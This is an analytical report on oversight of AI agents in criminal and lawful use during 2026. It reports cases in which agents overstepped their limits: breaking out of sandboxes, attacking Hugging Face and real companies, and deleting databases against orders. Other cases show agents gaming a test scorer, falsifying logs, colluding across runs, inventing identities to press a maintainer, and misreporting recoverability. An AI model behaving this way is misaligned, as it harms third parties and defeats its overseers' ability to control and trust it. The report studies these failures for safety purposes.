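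The agents themselves differed far more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though obeying paid better. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax test and 95% in the dice test. Developers have since replaced the models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exact rates are out of date. The difference still suggests that a criminal who uses an obedient agent loses a check he never decided to remove. A reluctant accomplice makes him argue for the plan and may refuse when he would otherwise have gone ahead.

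The participants don't closely resemble professional criminals. They were ordinary Americans on a website that pays people to take part in research, with a few cents at stake and no risk of punishment, and almost all of them were honest when they did the reporting themselves. Delegation can only reduce a reluctance that someone already has, and a man who has been extorting companies for years may have little left. The results probably apply better to people who haven't yet committed a crime, for whom an agent might make the first one easier. Moral distance could then increase the number of criminals without making existing ones less watchful.

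The experiments also measured what people asked the program to do, not whether they monitored it. Participants could not watch it work, approve its steps or choose not to see its reports. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt, responsibility and fear of punishment but found no clear pattern in the answers, so the experiments did not clearly show that delegation makes people feel less guilty. Moral distance is a reasonable but unconfirmed explanation of why vague instructions led to more cheating.

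### Does the wish for deniability reduce supervision?

A criminal who left an agent alone for deniability would probably give it a vague, innocent-sounding goal, avoid writing down anything that showed he expected a crime, and arrange for the records to disappear. He would also stay away from the results, or at least have somebody else collect them.

The operators in the published cases left evidence of their own involvement. Those behind "Skynet" wrote the crimes into their instructions. The beginner with 14 victims had the agent write a report on each successful break-in, then asked it how to make money from what it had stolen. The Chinese espionage group approved the move from looking for weaknesses to attacking them, although a state has more use for deniability than most criminals do. The Taiwan operator kept such a large archive that strangers could reconstruct his work.

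Some operators clearly wanted to hide who they were. Morris released his worm from another university, and the "Skynet" operators ran their agent on strangers' servers. But they hid by choosing where the program ran. Morris left the worm unsupervised because worms spread by themselves, and he tried to regain control once he saw what it was doing.

The wish to save time explains the low supervision in these cases at least as well as a wish for deniability does. It also explains why lawful programmers turn off approval steps, although they have no crime to deny. A criminal who stops checking to save time may still be glad of an excuse later, but in that case the wish for deniability did not cause the low supervision.

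Careless operators are more likely to appear in public cases, though, so one who had planned for deniability might not be among them. Good evidence of the motive would be a message in which an operator told a partner that he would rather not know what the agent was doing. Nobody who has published extracts from criminals' logs seems to have reported such a message.

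## How agents have failed their criminal operators

Criminals' logs contain examples of agents making mistakes, though they may not show that the criminals planned to stay ignorant. Three types of agent failure matter here, and they tend to hurt different people. In a competence error, the agent tries to do what its operator wants and does it badly. This usually hurts the operator, though it can hurt a victim more if the agent destroys something it was only meant to lock. In a scope failure, the agent does something its operator never wanted done, such as attacking a company he had no interest in. This mainly hurts bystanders, or victims who suffer more than he planned. The third type is loss of the ability to stop the agent, which could hurt anyone, including the operator.

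These types exclude attacks that simply don't work. An agent that tries a hundred websites and finds no way in has still made the attempt its operator ordered.

### The agent that shared its operator's files

The clearest case of an agent's incompetence in 2026 exposed its criminal operator to investigators. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, described the case at the end of July. The operator, the Zhuhai man mentioned earlier, ran a free agent framework called Hermes with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and sent it orders through Telegram. He had removed the local permission checks on four AI tools, including Hermes, but this did not affect safeguards at the companies hosting the models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused some of his requests and then disabled an account it believes was his.

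One of his orders led the agent to start a file server, a program that lets other computers download the contents of a folder. The agent started it in his home directory, which holds nearly everything a user keeps on a machine, so anyone on the internet could read his access keys, attack scripts, target lists, command history and the agent's own logs.

Unit 42 considers the exposure unintentional because the man was otherwise careful. He emptied the folders that had held his attack code, and he set OpenAI's Codex to store little on his machine. The inference is reasonable, but it isn't clear how he worded his instruction to the agent. If he asked it to share "my files", he was partly at fault.

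An approval step might not have saved him. The command that starts this kind of server doesn't have to name a folder, because it shares whichever one the agent is working in. An approval request would have shown him one short, routine line, and to notice the mistake he would have had to think about which folder the agent was in. In the terms used earlier, the possible loss L was large but the chance s that a review would catch the mistake was small. Opening the server's address once in a browser would have been a much better check.

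The unattended attacks gained him nothing. In a session from 7 May 2026, the only human input that Unit 42 recovered was the opening task. The agent looked for servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent then compared ten families of software and picked n8n, a tool for automating office work, partly because the published attack code had drawn so much interest from other programmers. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 n8n servers in China, probed roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. It reread the attack code only after this search, and saw that the method needed a web form open to anybody, whereas the forms it had found required a login. It scanned more than 50 other servers and found no open forms.

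In his manual attacks, by contrast, the man took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers used for data analysis. He also spent several days attacking a Malaysian government body, adjusting his method as he went. His results can't be fairly compared with the agent's, because he exploited different flaws in different software and had deleted a list of further targets before Unit 42 arrived.

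Unit 42 argues that the agent came close to succeeding, because its attack would have worked on targets with weaker default settings. But the agent itself chose to target n8n, which most owners hadn't left open to the attack, so the failure also reflects its poor judgement. Unlike the operator's manual attacks, the agent's mistakes hurt only the operator.

### Who left the server open?

Several criminals' files turned up on open servers in 2026, but agents were not necessarily to blame for every exposure. Panwar, of the security company CloudSEK, describes a Chinese-speaking thief whose home folder, with more than 142,000 files, was open to the internet in July. The thief ran Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and a fourth agent with their approval steps switched off. When an approval prompt still appeared, he lost his temper and told one of the agents, "Stop making me approve everything."

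It is unclear who started his file server, but a second machine of his had the same kind of open folder on the same port, which looks more like his usual way of moving files than one agent's mistake. His agents were also far more productive than the ones in Zhuhai. CloudSEK counted 12,048 records of break-ins on 8,996 websites built with WordPress, a popular publishing program. That campaign repeated one working method against a long list of sites, which requires much less judgement from an agent than choosing a new method.

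Two other cases are also weak evidence that agents fail their operators. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) covers an open server from which an operator, helped by Claude Code and OpenClaw, scanned millions of targets and broke into more than 900. How the server came to be open is unclear. According to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, the beginner with 14 victims broke into a server whose owner obtained his logs and happened to know the researchers.

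The most recent case, a campaign called BabidiGhost, is also the least well documented. Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* summarises a November 2026 report by the security firm SOCRadar. A French-speaking attacker left his prompts and 10 gigabytes of stolen data on an open server after nine days of attacks on more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls. He directed the agent closely, although the headline suggests it was left to itself. He typed 1,801 orders, about 200 a day, and the agent sent its model 5,779 requests, or roughly three per order.

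Of these five exposures, only the one in Zhuhai can be put down to an agent with any confidence.

### Ransomware that lost its own key

The most damaging competence error occurred in the JADEPUFFER extortion case. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) presents the case as the first documented ransomware attack that a language model drove from end to end. Clark, who heads threat research at Sysdig, gave the name to the operator, but newspapers soon used it for the agent. However, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, Clark clarified that a human had set up the infrastructure, found the first credentials and chosen the victim.

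The agent entered one machine through an old flaw in Langflow and collected passwords and keys. Its real target was a second machine, a company's production server, which held a database and a program that supplies other programs with their settings. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and used it to make an encrypted copy of all 1,342 settings, but its code did not save the key or send it anywhere. It then deleted the originals and their history and left a ransom note.

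The agent then deleted entire databases. According to a comment in its code, it had already copied the data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of any copy.

The operator had prepared no way to restore the settings, and Clark concludes that the victim could not get them back even by paying. But the published code leaves two narrow chances that a copy of the key survived. The agent reacted to the results of its commands, so the displayed key may have come back to it and stayed in its log. The agent also sent the key to the database inside the command that encrypted the settings, so a server that recorded every command would have kept a copy. The key would not bring back the deleted databases.

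| What the victim lost | Could the operator have returned it? | Could the victim have recovered it without him? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,342 settings, encrypted and then deleted | Only if the key survived in the agent's log | From a backup, or with a key found in the database's own records |
| The history of those settings, deleted | No sign that he had a copy | From a backup |
| Whole databases, deleted | Only if the agent really had copied them, and there is no evidence that it did | From a backup |

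The victim therefore suffered more than an ordinary ransomware victim, who can at least buy a decryption key. The operator lost too, because victims often ask an extortionist to unlock a sample of their files before they pay, and he probably couldn't have done it.

The operator might not have received the money anyway. The bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from bitcoin's technical documentation, which models have seen many times in training. It also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and someone empties it after every deposit. Clark can't tell whether the operator controls that wallet or the model reproduced the address from memory, in which case a payment would have gone to a stranger. The email address is more likely to be the operator's, because it appeared again in his next attack.

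Losing the key was an agent failure if the operator wanted to sell the data back. But some database extortionists have long deleted everything and demanded money anyway, and Sysdig never saw what this operator had told his agent. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, blames the operator. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), he calls the operator apparently unskilled and says the operator let the model encrypt a system without making sure that the keys were stored. Both may be at fault, since the agent lost the key and the operator skipped the check that a ransomware criminal has most reason to make.

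The evidence comes from one company, Sysdig. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* pointed out in July that no victim, police force or other security firm had confirmed the account, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. Clark mentions text that somebody had planted for the agent to read, so the first machine was probably a decoy. Information about the second machine seems to come mostly from the code that the agent sent through the first, not from an inspection of the damage.

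### Mistakes that look like success

JADEPUFFER's operator came back to the same Langflow machine later in July with a purpose-built ransomware program. It looks for about 180 types of file, including the formats that store trained AI models. Clark (2026) explains in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the program locks its encryption key with a second key, and only somebody who holds the matching private key can undo that and unlock the files. The program also has a trial mode that encrypts nothing, and it can resume after an interruption without ruining files it has already processed.

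Someone corrected the mistake between the two attacks. Sysdig, which was investigating the operator, had publicly explained the mistake before he returned, so he may have learned of it from the company.

The agent was good at repairing other errors. In the first attack, it corrected a failed login in 31 seconds. In the second, it broke out of a restricted environment in under five and a half minutes by writing six scripts, each correcting a fault in the one before. Those failures were visible, but losing the key produced no error message because every command worked. Agents seem to be much better at fixing visible errors than at noticing that a successful step has defeated the purpose of the job.

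An operator who reads the results can notice an agent's errors without knowing how to program. Cisco Talos recovered the sessions of a man who had AI build a system for sending mail to old and possibly third-party addresses, under the pretext of a privacy update, to find out which still worked. When a report claimed that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived, he didn't believe it and told the AI to investigate. He once asked it to reconstruct who had changed what, and when. In a substantial share of the sessions, the AI was repairing problems that its own earlier changes had caused. Even so, his mail failed a standard authentication check throughout the period that Talos could see, and Gmail began to limit it. He lost time to these errors and some of his mail went undelivered. The Chinese espionage group also lost time when it had to check credentials that Claude had invented.

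### Going beyond the order

Scope failures are harder to establish because the evidence has to show what the operator wanted. Tenable writes that the agents in the Taiwan campaign decided when to expand into new sectors, but it also agrees with an outside expert who said that humans selected the targets. Even if the agents chose the energy companies, the operator is unlikely to have objected, because those victims fitted his campaign well.

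The same doubt applies to the Monterrey water utility, because the attacker welcomed Claude's unrequested advice. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) adds only that Claude correctly identified the control interface as critical infrastructure.

JADEPUFFER's deletions are a better candidate for an agent failing its operator. The agent moved from deleting individual rows to deleting whole databases, and it gave its own reasons, including that one database was the largest. An extortionist who destroys data he could have sold back loses potential income. But without seeing the operator's instructions, nobody can rule out that he wanted destruction, and Clark describes his second attack as "destruction-first".

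The agent in the Zhuhai logs may have failed its operator by choosing targets in China, where he lives, although Unit 42 doesn't present this as a mistake. The agent found 647,017 n8n servers around the world and restricted itself to the roughly 4% in China. Many Russian-speaking ransomware groups forbid attacks on Russia and its neighbours, because the local police leave them alone as long as they rob foreigners. If the Zhuhai operator hoped for similar tolerance, his agent's choice of targets made that less likely. His first order may have asked for Chinese targets, however, in which case he chose the risk himself.

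None of the criminal cases published in 2026 seems to include a log in which an operator named one company, found that the agent had attacked another and told it to stop. Such a log would be a clear case of an agent attacking the wrong target. Mass attackers are unlikely to provide one, since they will rob any site they can get into and so have hardly any wrong targets. Someone extorting a few chosen companies has more to lose if the agent attacks others.

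### Two worms that got away

Programs without AI caused unplanned damage long before criminals had agents. The Morris worm did so in 1988, and two attacks in 2017 did so on a far larger scale.

WannaCry was ransomware that copied itself between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had recently fixed. It began spreading on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. In England it disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts, and the health service estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments as a result. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

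WannaCry's operators collected only around $140,000, or about 70 cents for each infected computer. Victims paid into the same three bitcoin addresses, so the attackers had no easy way to tell who had paid, and word soon spread that paying didn't bring files back. Human programmers made this mistake, which was a competence error much like the lost key. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, curbed the outbreak. He noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address before it did anything else. He registered the address, and new copies that got an answer from it shut themselves down.

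NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. The attackers hid it in an update to a tax program used by many companies in Ukraine, so they chose their first victims with some care. Once inside a network, it spread through the Windows flaw and by reusing passwords it found there. A multinational with one office in Ukraine could lose machines everywhere, as the shipping company Maersk did. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but the identification code that victims were supposed to send was random, so the attackers could not have used it to work out a decryption key. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denied involvement.

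WannaCry's makers had a reason to fix their payment system, because its faults lost them money, but they had no such reason to spare hospitals. NotPetya's makers aimed at Ukraine, but their program couldn't stop at the border, and it also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. Damage to an operator's own country doesn't restrain him if he doesn't suffer from it himself.

Neither worm made choices the way an agent does, though. Every copy of a worm applies the same rules to each computer it can reach, so someone who knew the code and the network could in principle predict where it would go. The damage grows because the copies multiply. If each copy infects three more computers, the tenth round alone adds 3¹⁰, or 59,049. An agent decides each step from what it has just found, and a second run with the same instructions may go differently. That makes its mistakes harder to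 foresee, but they don't multiply by themselves, so an agent that picks the wrong company has attacked only one wrong company.

Worms and agents also differ in how they can be stopped. Each copy of a worm carries everything it needs, so no one can switch off all the copies unless the makers have left a weakness like the one Hutchins found. An agent needs a model for every step, so whoever runs the model can halt it. But an agent often works around an obstacle, as JADEPUFFER's did, whereas WannaCry's copies all stopped when they received the same unexpected response.

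An agent that copied itself and found its own models to run on could spread like a worm and adapt as it went. The "Skynet" agent was a partial step in that direction, since it had instructions to keep finding new machines and was already running on a stranger's model.

### Has any criminal's agent resisted or escaped?

No criminal case made public by late November 2026 appears to show an agent escaping from its operator or resisting the operator's attempt to stop it. Tenable's survey of seven incidents up to August includes an AI system that broke out of its confinement, but that happened during a developer's safety testing.

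Models also refuse requests, which may infuriate operators but is different from acting against them. Cisco Talos describes a man building a tool to knock websites offline with almost 2,000 Android televisions that he apparently controlled. The model gave him the basic tool, then objected more and more strongly. It declined further work, as its developer had trained it to, and made no attempt to act against him.

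Software that an agent leaves behind can also keep running after the agent stops. JADEPUFFER's agent set up an ordinary script on the first machine to contact the operator's server every half hour. The script would keep doing this with no agent running. Panwar's thief was building a more durable system that would publish his commands on a public blockchain, a shared record that nobody can take down. Programs on infected machines would keep reading commands there after police had seized his servers. He had only run the system locally. If he had released it and then lost the key he needed to publish commands, even he might have been unable to stop the programs.

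No agent is known to have resisted a criminal operator's order to stop. This is evidence against such resistance because researchers have read many logs, where it would appear as an order to stop followed by more of the same activity. In the published extracts, operators complain instead that agents keep stopping to ask.

The lack of published cases in which an agent wouldn't stop is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Suppose researchers had the complete logs of ten criminal operators, and none contained such a case. If a quarter of all operators had experienced one, the chance of ten clean logs would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so the problem probably isn't that common. If one in ten had, the chance would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so researchers could easily have found no cases. The real logs are also incomplete, and the companies that publish them are mainly looking for victims and methods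 of attack.

Permissive operators also rarely test whether their agents will stop when told to. An operator who starts an agent and comes back the next day for the results may never give that order, so he may never find out whether the agent would obey it.

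## Whether criminal deployments came first

Like criminals, hobbyists, companies and AI laboratories leave agents alone without knowing whether they could stop them. The fourth premise of the larger claim is that criminal deployments are the first setting in which agents act with little human correction, so the dates matter as much as the degree of neglect. Criminal and other deployments should be compared separately for each kind of oversight.

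### Hobbyists

Hobbyists were running agents without approval steps by the spring of 2023. Auto-GPT, a free program that appeared that March, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop to pursue whatever goal its user typed in. It normally asked the user to approve every command. A "continuous mode" turned this off, and the program's instructions warned that it might then run forever or do things the user wouldn't have authorised. Whoever started ChaosGPT that April used this mode. More than two years later, the Chinese espionage group still required human approval at three points.

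Auto-GPT often got stuck, so it rarely mattered that nobody was checking it. Personal agents became far more useful, and more popular, with OpenClaw in early 2026. OpenClaw runs day and night on its owner's computer, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps and starts itself at regular intervals to check for tasks. Its owner may be asleep or at the office for most of the time it is active.

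In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a code change proposed by an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published an article attacking him by name. Its owner later wrote to him anonymously, saying they hadn't ordered the article or read it before it appeared. Shambaugh noted that the owner left the agent running for six days afterwards. The owner might not have stopped the article, so it's doubtful whether it counts as an agent failure, but it is a clear case of an agent hurting a stranger with almost no human correction.

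Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described a different problem the same month. She had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete and to wait for her agreement before acting, but it began deleting them. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her computer and shut it down. She thought her inbox had been so large that the program condensed the conversation to make room and lost her instruction to wait.

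The clearest published case of an agent carrying on after an order to stop involved a lawful user. Nothing suggests that the agent was resisting her. Her approval step was only an instruction to the model, so it worked only while it stayed in the model's context. An approval step in the harness would have halted the agent even if the model had lost her instruction.

### Companies and professional programmers

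Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, had the same problem in July 2025, about two months before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. He was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate customers' live databases from the ones its agent works on.

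Lemkin was working closely with his agent, and he corrected the damage himself. The best source on how closely lawful users generally supervise their agents is Anthropic, which can see how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

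Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the time between the user's message and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving every action and instead step in when something goes wrong. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most users were probably still at the screen. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026.

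Anthropic also sampled almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved somehow in 73% of them, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude made these judgements from the text surrounding each action, and Anthropic points out that customers may review an agent's work in ways it can't see. The share of actions with some human involvement was lower on complex tasks, where agents can do the most, at 67% compared with 87% on the simplest tasks.

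By the summer of 2026 the approval step had become even weaker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and that users approved 97% of the requests they received. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't alarming by itself. But in a coding study with 1,053 hired testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request per session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

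The earlier calculation assumed an error rate of 1% and a review that catches 80% of harmful mistakes, so a $2 review was worthwhile if a mistake would cost the operator more than $250. If a review catches 13.6% of harmful mistakes, as these figures suggest, that threshold rises to about $1,470. After 50 requests it is $4,000. A lawful firm with $5,000 at stake would then gain little more from a review than it costs, so it has almost as good a reason as a criminal to drop the approval step.

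The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than people working on their own projects. Anthropic was also justifying its decision to replace human approval with an automated check, which became the default for most individual and team customers on 14 August. In the study, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. If it works nearly as well outside the study, lawful programmers who no longer approve anything still have a protection that the "Skynet" operators left out of their harness.

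Serious harm also happens when a person approves each action. Anthropic had a model grade the damage in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had, without being explicitly asked, done something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures can't be used to estimate how often agents do such damage overall, because the sample contains only sessions that already looked suspicious.

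Lawful users also far outnumber criminal ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and its study of how they work drew on about 235,000 people. The Cairn campaign against 1,200 websites took roughly 9,200 hours of agent work a week, equal to the weekly use of about 460 average Claude Code users. An hour of a person's use isn't quite the same as an hour of an agent's work, but the difference in scale is so large that lawful users probably encountered most kinds of agent failure first.

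### Office agents that turned to hacking

Agents deployed for lawful work can also commit what looks like a crime without anyone asking them to. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models for their developers, gave agents routine office work on a network it built for a fictional firm. In Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, one agent managed a second that looked things up in the firm's internal documents. A user asked for a fact that appeared only in a restricted document, and the second agent reported that it didn't have permission to read it. The manager had instructions not to take no for an answer, and it kept pressing the second agent without any person taking part in their exchange. The second agent then found a weakness in the document system, gave itself administrator access and returned the information.

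In another experiment, someone asked an agent that ran a backup server to download a file containing malicious software. The server's protection blocked the download. The agent usually gave up at that point, but in some runs it switched off the protection and finished the download.

Irregular names four conditions that made such behaviour more likely:

- The agent could run any command it liked.
- Its instructions urged it to show initiative or treat the task as urgent.
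- It met an obstacle, such as a message refusing access.
- Two agents pushed each other to keep trying.

Companies create the first two for ordinary reasons, since a more independent agent finishes more of its work. But the evidence is limited because Irregular wrote the instructions itself, and telling an agent never to accept a refusal is close to telling it to find a way round. Irregular also doesn't report how often the agents turned to hacking, and it has a commercial interest in showing that they do.

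These break-ins count as agent failures only because a company ran the agents. A criminal would have welcomed them.

Many companies may also find it hard to stop an agent that goes wrong. Tenable cites a Kiteworks survey in which 60% of organisations said they couldn't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent and 63% said they couldn't hold agents to their assigned purpose. Kiteworks sells data-security software, so it gains from such answers, and organisations that have never tried to stop an agent quickly may be guessing.

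### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious agent failures published in 2026 happened at organisations that build or test AI models. OpenAI described the largest in a technical report in August. It had been measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see everything the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work and the automatic review it uses in its products. The remaining oversight was mainly an isolated environment (a sandbox) meant to keep the agents off the internet, and security software that monitored the surrounding network.

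The first signs of trouble came in May, during training. OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents tasks that they couldn't finish without the internet. The agents began leaving one another notes on an internal server meant only to supply them with software. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the notes and some of the forbidden access.

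A month later, on 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were probing its internal network during a test. The staff found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. It continued until 4 July, when the server failed under the agents' activity. OpenAI then took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weak points it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July.

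The next day, agents found another way to leave notes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did with it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI could remove confidential information from their account. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

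The investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal an answer key. Many had impossible tasks. They had worked out how to produce the secret codes that would count as success, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. They hoped that records of earlier tests on Hugging Face would show them how to get past that check. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the test, but they joined anyway because it might help the other agents cheat.

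Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. By the morning of 12 July the agents had lost much of their momentum because many runs had ended, including those of every coordinator the investigators had identified, and because the break-in had turned up little about the scorer. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

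OpenAI got an alert about odd activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It then blocked the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* had reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it. OpenAI's dates are consistent with that.

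Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's responses are what the formula for reviews would predict. Its staff acted within a day when the agents broke OpenAI's own server, but let the agents continue when they were only behaving strangely. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests also concerned its own network. OpenAI had a great deal to lose from a break-in at another company too, but nobody at OpenAI was watching for one.

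Ending a run was also not enough to stop the tests. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. The logs were difficult to interpret afterwards because the agents had been learning to falsify them. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had made a command look like a different one, though always on a small scale.

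OpenAI's agents may have caused trouble outside the company even earlier. Fortune (2026) reported in September that independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a little-used German website about programming. Over roughly two months, the agents had exchanged advice there on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way around the deletions for the others. Fortune attributes the agents to OpenAI. About half the accounts had names that referred to the company, though anyone can choose such a name. If the attribution is right, the first people who tried to correct these agents were moderators with no connection to them.

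### Three organisations and an open connection

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a total of three real organisations. The earliest was in April.

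Irregular, the company that ran the office experiments, had supplied the test environment. The environment was supposed to be offline, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left an internet connection open. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. When the models reached real systems, they treated them as part of the exercise. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, and neither company had read the transcripts closely enough to notice.

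In the worst case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued in all four even after it eventually identified the systems as real.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real computers ran it within about an hour. The registry's security system then removed it. In the third, an unreleased test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then concluded that the company was real and stopped by itself.

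Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, found all three cases by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. At the end of the month it was still trying to reach one of them. The other two had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them. No one corrected the earliest run until about three months later, and then only because another laboratory's failure had prompted Anthropic to look.

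Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than a model failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models' reasoning, which explained away evidence that the targets were real, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It admitted that it had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. In training, its automated monitors had flagged some flawed tasks, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

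### The British institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident within days. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI hadn't sanctioned. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

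The most serious incident began when an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left messages and accounts behind, and agents in later runs found and used them.

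AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. The agents weren't told to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a mistake in the task also made it look unsolvable by legitimate means. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. The unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July, so AISI took at most three days to stop them. It found no resulting harm, but says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being careful.

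OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July, and Anthropic had stopped its own cybersecurity tests by 25 July. AISI later wrote that it hadn't revisited its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved.

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, Anthropic did so by mistake, and OpenAI tried to prevent it. All three had switched off safeguards that they or the models' developers normally use. In this respect they were more permissive than the criminals, few of whom can switch off such safeguards in the strongest closed models.

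### Correction that comes late

Supporters of the premise can reply that the developers did correct the problems, even if late. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all stopped their agents, contacted at least some of the people affected and changed how they work. Anthropic built a monitor that, when an agent tries to escape a test, can block the attempt, end the task and alert a person. It also paused its riskier training for several weeks and asked outside testers to confirm, before each test, that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved. AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

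Lawful users also usually answer to someone, such as an employer, a customer or a regulator. Criminals answer to no one, or at most to a partner who cares about the money, and have no wish to repair the harm their agents do to strangers. They correct an agent when its mistakes hurt them. For example, somebody fixed the lost-key problem before JADEPUFFER's second attack, but no one has reported that its operator did anything for the company whose databases the agent had deleted.

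This difference makes the premise more plausible if "little human correction" covers the whole period from an agent's mistake to its repair, but not if it covers only the time when the agent is acting. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for three days without anyone at OpenAI intervening, and the repairs came afterwards. A laboratory also repairs only the harm it finds. If Hugging Face had kept quiet about its break-in, OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise its own agents, and Anthropic might never have reviewed its runs from April.

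The same is true of hobbyists, who have fewer people to answer to than companies do. Matplotlib's maintainers could not reach the owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh until the owner chose to write to him. An anonymous hobbyist with an agent on a home computer may be about as hard to hold responsible as a criminal.

### The order for each kind of oversight

The table shows the evidence for each of the four settings. The Claude Code figures appear under companies, but they include hobbyists, whom Anthropic doesn't count separately.

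| Setting | Approving actions in advance | Watching live | Inspecting and repairing afterwards | Stopping the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | In Taiwan people chose the targets but not the individual steps, according to Tenable | Unit 42 recovered only one human message from a whole session in May 2026 | Cisco Talos saw a man question his agent's report; no published case shows a criminal repairing a victim's systems | Tenable reports no criminal who lost this power |
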